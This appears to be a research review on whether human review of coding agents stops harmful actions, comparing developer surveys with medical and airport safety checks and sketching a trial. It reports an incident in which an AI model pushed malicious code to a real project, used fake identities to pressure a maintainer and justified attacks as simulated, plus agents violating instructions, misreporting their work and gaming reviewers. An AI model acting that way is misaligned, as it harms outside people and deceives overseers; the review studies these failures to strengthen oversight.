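A developer who uses a coding agent can check both the code it writes and the actions it takes, such as running commands, reading files or connecting to outside services. An action can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers in 25 countries about both kinds of checking. They recruited respondents online in August and September 2026, and about half used agents every day. Respondents reported how carefully they reviewed code in recent work, and how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The researchers did not set tasks or examine logs.

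| Group | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 130 of 203 (64%) |
| Carefully reviewed most or all code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Reviewed code less carefully | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Reported no such problem | 20 of 46 (43%) |

Careful code reviewers were not significantly less likely to approve actions with little or no checking, but the sample was fairly small, so the two habits may still be related. If 67% of the other developers approve actions this way, the 95% interval that Wu and colleagues report is consistent with anywhere from about 45% to 74% of careful reviewers doing so. The use of self-reports may also hide a real connection, since Dissanayake and colleagues found them a poor way to compare how thorough different people are.

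Approving a familiar or harmless action without close review can also be sensible, but the survey included risky actions too. The share of developers who often approved these without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported doing this more than others for six of the seven types of action.

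Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem were not more careful either. The gap between them and other developers remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though other differences, such as the kind of work people do, could still explain it. A company should therefore not assume that telling its engineers about past incidents will make them read approval requests more closely.

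Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show the exact lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Alternatively, conscientious developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely.

Wu and colleagues asked developers how independently they let agents work on each of 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers and differences between activities for only 2.1%, with most of the rest unexplained. If developers had matched their supervision to the risk of the task, their answers would probably have differed more between activities. Developers who gave agents more freedom did not compensate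 with more safeguards, and they tended to approve more actions without close review.

These results support the claim that the effect of review depends on who delivers it. They also show how a company could overestimate its protection. Sixty-three percent of respondents required approval or warnings before risky actions, so many of those actions should reach a person. If that person clicks "approve" without reading, reach is high but fidelity is low. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents had done, so most would have trouble discovering this afterwards.

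Sixty-nine percent of respondents also agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

### Automatic approval and interruptions

Users can let an agent take some or all actions automatically instead of approving each one. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, studied this in a February 2026 report, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*. According to Wu and colleagues, the report used records from millions of sessions and found that experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

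One explanation is neglect. People may tire of approval requests, turn them off, and interrupt only when the agent is slow or annoying. Another is that experienced users have switched to *supervision by exception*, in which they let routine actions proceed but watch for trouble and step in when they see it. In Baum and Laux's terms, they would have replaced a gate with a switch, which works only while they keep watching.

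The same log can fit both explanations. Suppose two engineers each supervise an agent that takes 500 actions in a week.

| | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that went through automatically | 450 | 450 |
| Interruptions | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful actions the agent attempted | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful actions the engineer stopped | 8 | 1 |

An ordinary log contains only the top two rows, and the engineers look identical in both. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need to know which actions were harmful and why each engineer interrupted.

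Most interruptions may have little to do with preventing harm. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A user may therefore be good at keeping an agent on task without being good at stopping dangerous actions. Timing also matters, because an engineer can usually undo a bad edit but cannot recall data the agent has already sent out.

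The same pattern could arise without anyone becoming a better or worse reviewer. Experienced users may give agents longer and harder tasks, which create more occasions to interrupt. People who distrust agents may also stop using them, which would make the remaining experienced users more trusting on average.

Reading the conversations helps only partly. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for breakdowns between developers and agents. They found 16,118 episodes. The agent had violated an explicit instruction in 38% of them and misreported its own work in 23%, for example by claiming success too early. Tang and colleagues call all of these episodes misalignment, but many were honest misunderstandings.

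An episode counted only if the developer visibly objected. The researchers excluded faults that developers fixed without comment, and they could not detect faults that nobody noticed. The overall rate of episodes fell over time, but this could mean either that agents improved or that developers objected less. Violated instructions and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the episodes. Inaccurate reports are especially troublesome for review because people often use an agent's account of its work to decide what to check.

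### Whether oversight erodes reviewers' skills

If experienced users review less closely, they may also become less able to review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users are losing this ability, partly because of how agents are designed. Agents produce more material than a person can follow and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. Since the agent does the work, users also get less practice and lose track of how the work is going, which leaves them poorly prepared when the agent fails. Their argument extends Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation to AI agents.

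The paper presents no new data, and the studies it cites support some parts of the argument better than others. The evidence of shortcuts and inattention is fairly direct. For example, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found that experienced developers sometimes treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Developers have also publicly described approving agents' requests as tedious.

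The evidence for a lasting loss of reviewing skill is less direct. It includes research on other kinds of automation, self-reports, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Brain activity during essay writing is weak evidence of whether an engineer can spot a dangerous change. A better test would measure engineers' detection rates before and after a year of overseeing agents, and compare them with those of engineers who kept writing code themselves. Dissanayake and colleagues detected no effect of experience with AI agents, but their experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill.

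Mitchell and colleagues also forecast that overseers' fatigue could affect how developers train future AI agents. Tired overseers approve work too easily. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training could favour confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. Overseers would then check even less, making their approvals an even worse guide for training.

Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a possibility, and it depends on how much developers train on users' approvals. They note that developers are shifting towards feedback from AI systems, and see this as a further loss of human correction. The shift would also weaken this loop, because users' approvals would influence training less.

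They also respond to critics who expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often during a long plan. This is a good reason to think that overseeing agents is harder, but it does not show that people get worse at it with practice.

They respond to a second objection, that better displays and records will solve the problem, by arguing that better tools cannot fix fatigue or a lack of expertise. The third display study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues somewhat supports their doubts, since people caught no more wrong answers with the improved display.

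They recommend combining several remedies, including regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Schlicker and colleagues' trial with physicians found no overall benefit from judging first, so this measure may not work on its own. Regular unaided work seems a more natural way to preserve skill, but it's easy to overlook that engineers would give up some of the time that agents save them.

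### A malicious change that a reviewer refused

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a rare real-life case in which a reviewer stopped a misaligned act. The institute (AISI) is a government organisation that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, which had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

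In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm.

AISI's own oversight was less effective. The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI had no purpose-built live monitoring for the evaluation. Its security team eventually noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. Until then, the agents could act online without anyone at AISI approving each step. A volunteer or developer outside the test, who had not agreed to oversee anything, therefore had to catch the malicious code.

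AISI acknowledges that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. Some runs also had faulty instructions that led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. But agents sometimes went beyond the rules even when they had the information they needed, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour.

AISI researchers later replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in other models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) adds that telling Mythos 5 that the target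 was a real person outside the test did not make it attack less often.

These replays matter for review because people sometimes read a model's reasoning to decide whether its actions are acceptable. A reviewer who read that the targets were simulated might conclude that nothing was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, and they advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

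Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes its model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they more often stated that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models might behave worse in ordinary work than in the replays, and reviewers would have more to catch than the tests suggest.

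The maintainer's refusal shows that a person can stop a malicious change from a capable model, even when the model lies and applies social pressure. This was plausibly possible because the maintainer had the authority to refuse, and because a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment instead of trusting the submitter's account.

The case cannot show how often review would succeed, because one success in one attempt gives an exact 95% interval of 2.5% to 100% for the chance of catching such an attack. Counting all 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI catalogued would not improve the estimate, because many were connected and not all of them reached a reviewer. AISI discovered the incident through its own security alert, so the case did not become known only because the reviewer succeeded. Elsewhere, though, malicious changes that reviewers miss may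 never be discovered.

Open-source maintainers also have more reason to be suspicious of the code they review than an engineer who works with her own company's agents every day. Their code comes from strangers, and they have particular reason for suspicion when unfamiliar accounts press them to accept it. AISI judged that, even with a wary outsider reviewing the code, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

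## What studies of human checks in medicine and security found

Companies have reviewed AI agents' work for only a few years, and hardly anyone has measured whether this reduces harm. Hospitals and airports have relied on human checks for much longer, and researchers have studied some of these checks in hundreds of thousands of patients. Surgical checklists and computer-aided mammography looked promising in early studies, but large studies of routine use found little or no benefit.

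### Surgical safety checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items verify a fact, such as the patient's identity or the number of sponges. Others make the team talk, for example by having everyone give their name and role.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients' outcomes before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison for 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

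| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Source of complication data | Trained collectors who followed patients | Administrative records |
| Evidence of delivery | All six measured safety steps done for 34.2% → 56.7% of patients | Hospitals reported at least 98% compliance after June 2010 |

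The Ontario result does not rule out a benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio for death is 0.80 to 1.03, which is consistent with a fall of up to a fifth but not with the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

### Why the checklist studies disagree

Poor delivery of the checklist is one possible reason. Ontario did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. Hospitals reported their own compliance figures, which the surgeon and safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory.

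In that hospital, the odds of death fell for patients with a complete checklist (odds ratio 0.23) and rose for those with none (1.57). These figures may be weaker evidence for the value of good delivery than they seem, because staff may skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway. Urbach and colleagues think such selection probably explains much of the apparent harm from skipping it. A company that compared thoroughly reviewed changes with skimmed ones could be misled in the same way, since engineers may skim most when rushing to fix an outage.

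Study design may also explain some of the difference. Both studies compared periods before and after the checklist, with no control group. The eight hospitals had a local project leader and management support, and their staff knew about the study. People often perform better when they know they are being watched. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room did not account for the improvement, but teams without an observer could still have been trying harder. Haynes and colleagues also started collecting data in the first week of checklist use, while Urbach and colleagues waited three months, by which time any early enthusiasm could have faded.

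Selective publication could add to this. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. If only those six had published their results, the checklist would have seemed to work everywhere.

Ontario's patients also started with a lower risk. A fifth had eye operations, and about 61% had day surgery, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals. Their lower risk left less room for improvement, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate started at 1.71%, higher than in the eight hospitals, and fell only to 1.58%.

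The results on deaths differ less if one compares Ontario only with the four study hospitals in high-income countries. The death rate in those hospitals fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, or from roughly 18 deaths to 11, which could easily be chance. The results on complications are harder to reconcile, since complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in those four hospitals but hardly at all in Ontario. Administrative records may have missed some of the change.

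The results from individual hospitals also leave some doubt about how the checklist works. At one hospital in a poorer country, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Staff gave antibiotics properly to 96% of patients, up from 30%, and infections at the surgical site fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, so the mechanism seems fairly clear. At a hospital in a richer country, staff completed all six measured steps for 94% of patients both before and after the hospital adopted the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork might explain this, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure whether teams carried out the introductions and briefings.

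When Urbach and colleagues published their study, no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked. Haugen and colleagues reported one in 2015, in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist can therefore probably reduce complications when hospitals introduce it well, but Ontario's experience suggests that requiring it does not guarantee that complications will fall.

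Much like Ontario's hospitals, a company that requires approval of every change and reports 99% compliance has not shown what happened during the reviews. But a surgical checklist mostly reminds people of steps they already agree are right, and nobody in the operating room is trying to get around it. A coding agent that had learned a reviewer's checklist could satisfy every item and still cause harm that the list does not cover.

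### Double-checking of medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a child. The check is *independent* if the second nurse works out the dose and other details without knowing what the first nurse concluded. It is *primed* if the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "this should be five millilitres, can you check?"

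In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a paediatric hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses.

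| Check the nurses carried out | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Compliance was 93.5% when measured only by whether two checks were completed, but if the purpose was to get a second opinion that did not depend on the first, fidelity was 1%.

Where policy required double-checks, double-checking had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21) or with how severe the errors could have been. This result mainly concerns primed checks, since 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether independent checking works.

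Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy did not require it, and errors were less likely on those doses (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). These nurses may have asked for help because something had seemed wrong, which gave the second nurse a specific question to answer, or they may have been more careful to begin with. The intervals for voluntary and required checks overlap considerably, so the study does not establish that voluntary checks work better.

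*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses discussed the incorrect step without recognising that it was wrong.

The wider evidence is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies. Three were of good quality, and only one of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Double-checking also takes a lot of time. Westbrook and colleagues measured an average of 6.4 minutes per check, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

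The distinction between independent and primed checks applies directly to AI review. An engineer who reads the agent's explanation before the code, or who reruns the tests the agent chose, is doing a primed check. The priming could also be worse than it is among nurses, who share what they honestly believe, because a misaligned agent could choose what to share in order to mislead.

Independent checks are harder with code, though. A nurse can recalculate a dose in a minute or two and compare two numbers. An engineer who rewrote a 300-line change from scratch would lose most of the time the agent had saved her, and her version would probably differ from the agent's in many harmless ways. Independence is also lost if the reviewer makes a judgment first but then defers, as many of the physicians judging heart sounds did in Schlicker and colleagues' trial. It might be more realistic for the engineer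 to write down what the change should and should not do before opening it.

### Computer-aided mammography

In breast cancer screening, computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist takes another look at them. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* provided some of the early evidence in its favour. Nineteen radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women who later developed cancer between screenings. With the software, they detected cancer in 42.1% of readings of those 31 cases, up from 32.2%, and 17 of the 19 improved.

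But with the software, the radiologists also recalled more healthy women for further tests, 23.9% compared with 16.9% without it. The pooled figures give a d′ of about 0.50 without the software and 0.51 with it, so the radiologists had become more willing to recall women but hardly any better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. This may be because the software marked 73 of the 89 healthy cases, while it marked the site of the cancer in only 16 of the 31 cancer cases.

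The results in routine use were worse. *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced the software between 1998 and 2002. The cancer detection rate rose only slightly, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms, and overall accuracy was lower with the software (AUROC 0.871, compared with 0.919 without it). Contemporary OB/GYN reported that specificity, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly clear, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and that biopsies rose by 19.7%. The fall in specificity means about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women screened.

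Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) studied more than 625,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography with and without Computer-aided Detection*, a fairly good test of whether radiologists just needed time to learn the new software. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was nearly identical. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, was significantly lower with the software. This comparison is especially informative because differences in skill between radiologists cannot explain it. Some of them may have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

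By then the software was in wide use, and American insurers were paying extra for it. In a commentary adapted in The Hospitalist as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton called for Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to stop these payments. Companies may similarly find it hard to drop a review tool once customers or regulators expect it.

The software did look useful as a substitute for a second reader. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a British trial with 31,057 women, one reader with the software detected 87.2% of the cancers, while two readers without it detected 87.7%, although the single reader recalled slightly more women. The American studies measured whether the software improved a single reader's performance. A company evaluating an AI tool should decide whether it wants to know if the tool can replace a second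 reviewer or if it can help a single reviewer do better, because success in one role doesn't guarantee success in the other.

### AI-supported screening in Sweden

Modern AI systems read mammograms much better than the older software did. The Swedish MASAI trial used one to mark suspicious areas and to sort mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI.

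*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The cancer detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field.

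| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which met the researchers' preset standard that the AI arrangement be no more than 20% worse. They did not show that it reduced interval cancers. The arrangement reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

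Most of the rise in sensitivity to 80.5% comes from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With its lower rate of interval cancers but no extra detections, the AI group would have had a sensitivity of 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.55), or about 76%. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

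A company would have the same difficulty if it calculated its detection rate from the misaligned changes its engineers caught and those that later caused trouble. A new procedure could raise that rate by catching more minor misbehaviour without stopping any more of the serious cases. Counting the serious cases that get through, as MASAI did, is a better test of protection. But interval cancers are usually found within a couple of years, while a misaligned change might never be found.

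MASAI also supports testing a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which a separate AI system decides which changes need review by two engineers. However, the AI in MASAI examined mammograms, which it had not produced. A system that screens a coding agent's work might miss the same errors as the agent, especially if both come from the same developer. The confidence rules that Shi and colleagues tried would have withheld from people many of the errors they could have corrected. MASAI also compared whole arrangements, so it does not show how much the radiologists added to the AI. England has begun a larger trial of AI in breast screening, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

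### Searching for rare targets

Fewer than one in a hundred women screened in these studies had cancer, and serious misbehaviour by AI agents may be rarer still. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues tested how rarity affects people who search images. They asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

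In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that when targets are rare, people mainly change their threshold for reporting one. Their ability to tell targets from other objects, measured by d′, changes little. Because they answer "no" more readily, they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. A check can therefore become less protective while d′ stays about the same.

In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff proposed a less worrying explanation for why people miss rare targets. People who press "no" hundreds of times in a row may press it by reflex when a target finally appears, and notice a moment too late. When Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect went away. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder images that resembled X-rays of luggage, and found that people still missed many rare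 targets even when they could correct themselves. Slips of the finger probably account for part of the effect in easy tasks and a smaller part in difficult ones.

Experts doing their ordinary work also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. This is one study with few readers, but it avoids the usual objection that laboratory volunteers don't care about the result. It is also further evidence that tests with frequent faults overstate how many faults people catch at work.

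The shift in threshold seems likely to carry over to engineers who approve hundreds of sound changes in a row. But code review differs from visual search in some helpful ways. An engineer can run the program, and she often has reason to object because ordinary bugs are much more common than sabotage, so she may stay in the habit of objecting. We don't know whether that habit helps her notice deliberate misbehaviour. She might instead come to read every oddity as another bug.

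### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports use *threat image projection* to make rare targets appear more often. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software shows that the threat was artificial, and if she lets the bag through, it shows what she missed. Supervisors can measure detection rates during ordinary work, and screeners get feedback they would almost never get from real threats.

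Some evidence suggests that practice with frequent targets and feedback helps people detect rare ones. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners on simulated bags. The screeners detected more threats when half of the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. They also did better with rare threats just after a block with frequent threats and full feedback than they had before it. This was a short test at the end of training, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts or whether projected images have the same effect during a normal shift.

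A company could plant misaligned changes in its engineers' queues in the same way. Unlike a projected gun, which exists only on the screen, a planted change is real code that somebody has to remove before it does damage. Airport screeners may also learn to recognise the pictures in the software's library, which would raise their scores without making them better at finding real weapons. Engineers could likewise learn the style of whoever writes the planted changes.

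Airport screening resembles the review of misaligned AI more than the medical examples do, because smugglers hide things on purpose. Tumours and wrong doses can be hard to spot, but usually nobody is trying to hide them. A misaligned agent could put a harmful change where reviewers look least and give a false explanation to get it approved. It may also have more influence over the review than a smuggler, who usually can't affect what the X-ray machine shows. A coding agent writes the summary, often picks the tests, and may be able to propose another version after each refusal. Detection rates from hospitals and airports are therefore more useful for predicting how engineers will handle unintentional errors than how they will handle an agent that is trying to deceive them.

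## Designing a trial of whether review catches misaligned behaviour

None of the studies so far measured how many misaligned changes engineers stop in their ordinary work. A company that uses coding agents could measure this with a trial. Suppose it has 40 engineers in eight teams of five, and each engineer reviews about 50 changes a week. It would have to decide what to randomise, how to plant faults without causing damage, and how to allow for agents that may behave differently during a test. Numbers without a named source are invented for illustration.

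### A written theory and a feasibility study

The company would start by writing down what its current review consists of and how a better version should work. A redesigned review could combine several ideas that earlier experiments suggested but did not test together:

- Before opening a change, the engineer writes down what it should and should not do.
- The screen lists the requirements that no test covers.
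- An automated checker warns about suspicious lines.
- The engineer has protected time, and refusing a change takes no more effort than approving it.
- If she abandons an objection after reading the agent's explanation, a second engineer decides.

The programme theory is that the engineer can compare the change with her own written expectations, which did not come from the agent. She uses the list of untested requirements to decide what to test, her tests produce evidence of the fault, and that evidence leads her to refuse the change. The company might predict that engineers will stop 60% of planted faults with the redesign and 40% without it, and that false alarms will rise by at most 5 percentage points. It should also write down what results would count against the theory. If engineers catch more faults only when the checker has already flagged them, they are probably not producing independent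 evidence, and the checker might do as well alone.

A feasibility study with two more teams could then run for four weeks, though ten engineers are too few to show whether the redesign works.

| Question | Go ahead if |
|---|---|
| Can engineers tell planted changes from real ones? | They guess correctly at most 60% of the time when half are planted |
| Does the removal procedure work? | It stops every planted change, including in drills where one safeguard fails |
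| Will engineers take part? | At least 80% agree |
| Do engineers follow the redesign? | They write down their expectations first for at least 70% of changes |
| Do assessors agree on which real acts were harmful? | Their agreement is well above chance |

### Four ways to handle a change

The trial should compare the redesigned review with current review, automated review and no review. Only the redesigned and current reviews need engineers, so the company can divide the eight teams between those two conditions. If it divided them among all four, each condition would have only two teams, and one unusually good team could decide the result.

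| Condition | How the company obtains the result |
|---|---|
| No review | It runs planted changes through the automated tests in an isolated copy of the system |
| Current review | Teams work as they do now |
| Redesigned review | Teams switch to the redesign |
| Automated review | A separate AI system judges every change in the background, and nobody acts on its verdict |

The isolated run shows how much the other safeguards achieve without a reviewer. If tests alone stop 15 of 100 planted faults, and tests and current review together stop 45, review adds 30. The company could also drop review in live work for changes that can do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as wording in internal documents, but the result would be weak evidence about the effect of review on code that handles payments.

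Running the automated reviewer in the background avoids a gap in an earlier trial of algorithmic advice to a judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) notes that evaluating the algorithm alone was especially difficult because the trial had no condition in which the algorithm made the decisions. However, the background run measures only whether the automated reviewer recognises faults, not how behaviour would change if it replaced the engineers. Developers might then give agents riskier tasks, and agents might learn what the reviewer fails to catch.

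Current review also needs a careful description, because engineers may already use AI assistants to check code. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had run studies of how access to AI changes people's performance. Several warned that the measured effect depends on which tools the comparison group has. One pointed out that a drug trial's control group probably can't get the drug elsewhere, whereas people can easily get an AI model. The company should therefore record which tools engineers use under current review. It could also offer an amnesty at the end of the trial, a practice the experts described, so that participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

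Engineers will know which kind of review they are doing, and some may try harder because the redesign is new. The company can still avoid telling the people who score the results which kind of review each team did.

### What counts as a harmful act stopped

The primary outcome would be the share of planted harmful acts that the company's process stops before they take effect. A planted code change counts as stopped if it would not have entered the main code in a harmful form. If an engineer rejects a change because of its formatting and the agent resubmits it, the evaluators follow it to the final decision. If the engineer recognises the danger but her manager overrules her, the evaluators record the change as recognised but not stopped.

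The company should insert planted changes before the step that selects changes for review. If it put them straight into engineers' queues, the trial would not measure reach, the first factor in the chain of reach, fidelity, detection and action.

Evaluators should also score whether reviewers notice a problem separately from whether they correct it. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) tested an AI chatbot on chemistry results containing deliberate errors. In one case the chatbot eventually recognised that the experiment's scale was wrong but kept a conclusion that depended on that scale. An engineer might likewise spot a weakened test and ask the agent to restore it, but leave the faulty function that the test was meant to expose.

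Lavinda also proposes measuring false alarms by preparing each case in a sound version and a faulty version that differ in exactly one fact. In the trial, half the engineers would receive the sound version of a planted change and half the faulty one. If they object to both equally often, they are reacting to something other than the fault. The matching has to be strict. In Lavinda's pilot, some faulty versions differed in more than the intended fact, which makes it harder to tell what the chatbot was responding to.

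Besides the primary outcome, the company would report the false alarm rate, how long sound changes are delayed, and the minutes engineers spend on each change. These measures can affect whether a redesign that works is worth adopting. Over 20 weeks, the 40 engineers would review 40,000 changes. If 0.1% of them were misaligned, there would be 40 misaligned changes, and raising the share stopped from 40% to 60% would stop 8 more. If the redesign added 6 minutes to every review, it would take 4,000 extra hours, or 500 hours for each additional misaligned change stopped. That may be worthwhile for code that protects passwords but wasteful for most other code, so the company might use the redesign only where a misaligned change could do serious harm.

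Real misaligned acts would make a poor primary outcome. There would be few of them, nobody would know how many had gone unnoticed, and assessors may disagree about which were harmful. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) reports a pilot in which ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors by clinical AI systems. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.28 on whether there was an error and 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm. Planted faults reduce this disagreement because the company decides in advance what is wrong with each one. For real acts, at least two assessors should independently judge each case against written criteria.

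### Why randomising single changes can mislead

The simplest trial would randomise each change by coin toss, so that each engineer used the redesign for about half of her reviews. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, used this approach for bail decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how court staff calculated a risk score for people who had been arrested and showed it to the judge only if the case number was even. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released people without requiring cash in 74.4% of those with the score and 74.8% of those without it.

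The analysis assumed that showing the score in one case did not affect the judge's decision in another. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) questions this assumption, especially since a single judge made all the decisions. A judge who sees a score in only half of the cases may never get used to relying on it. The trial would then measure the effect of showing the score half the time, but a court would want to know the effect of showing it in every case.

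In Raji and Liu's model, a person who would have decided differently from the algorithm follows its advice with some probability, and that probability depends on earlier cases. They describe three ways this could happen, which apply readily to an engineer who receives warnings from an automated checker:

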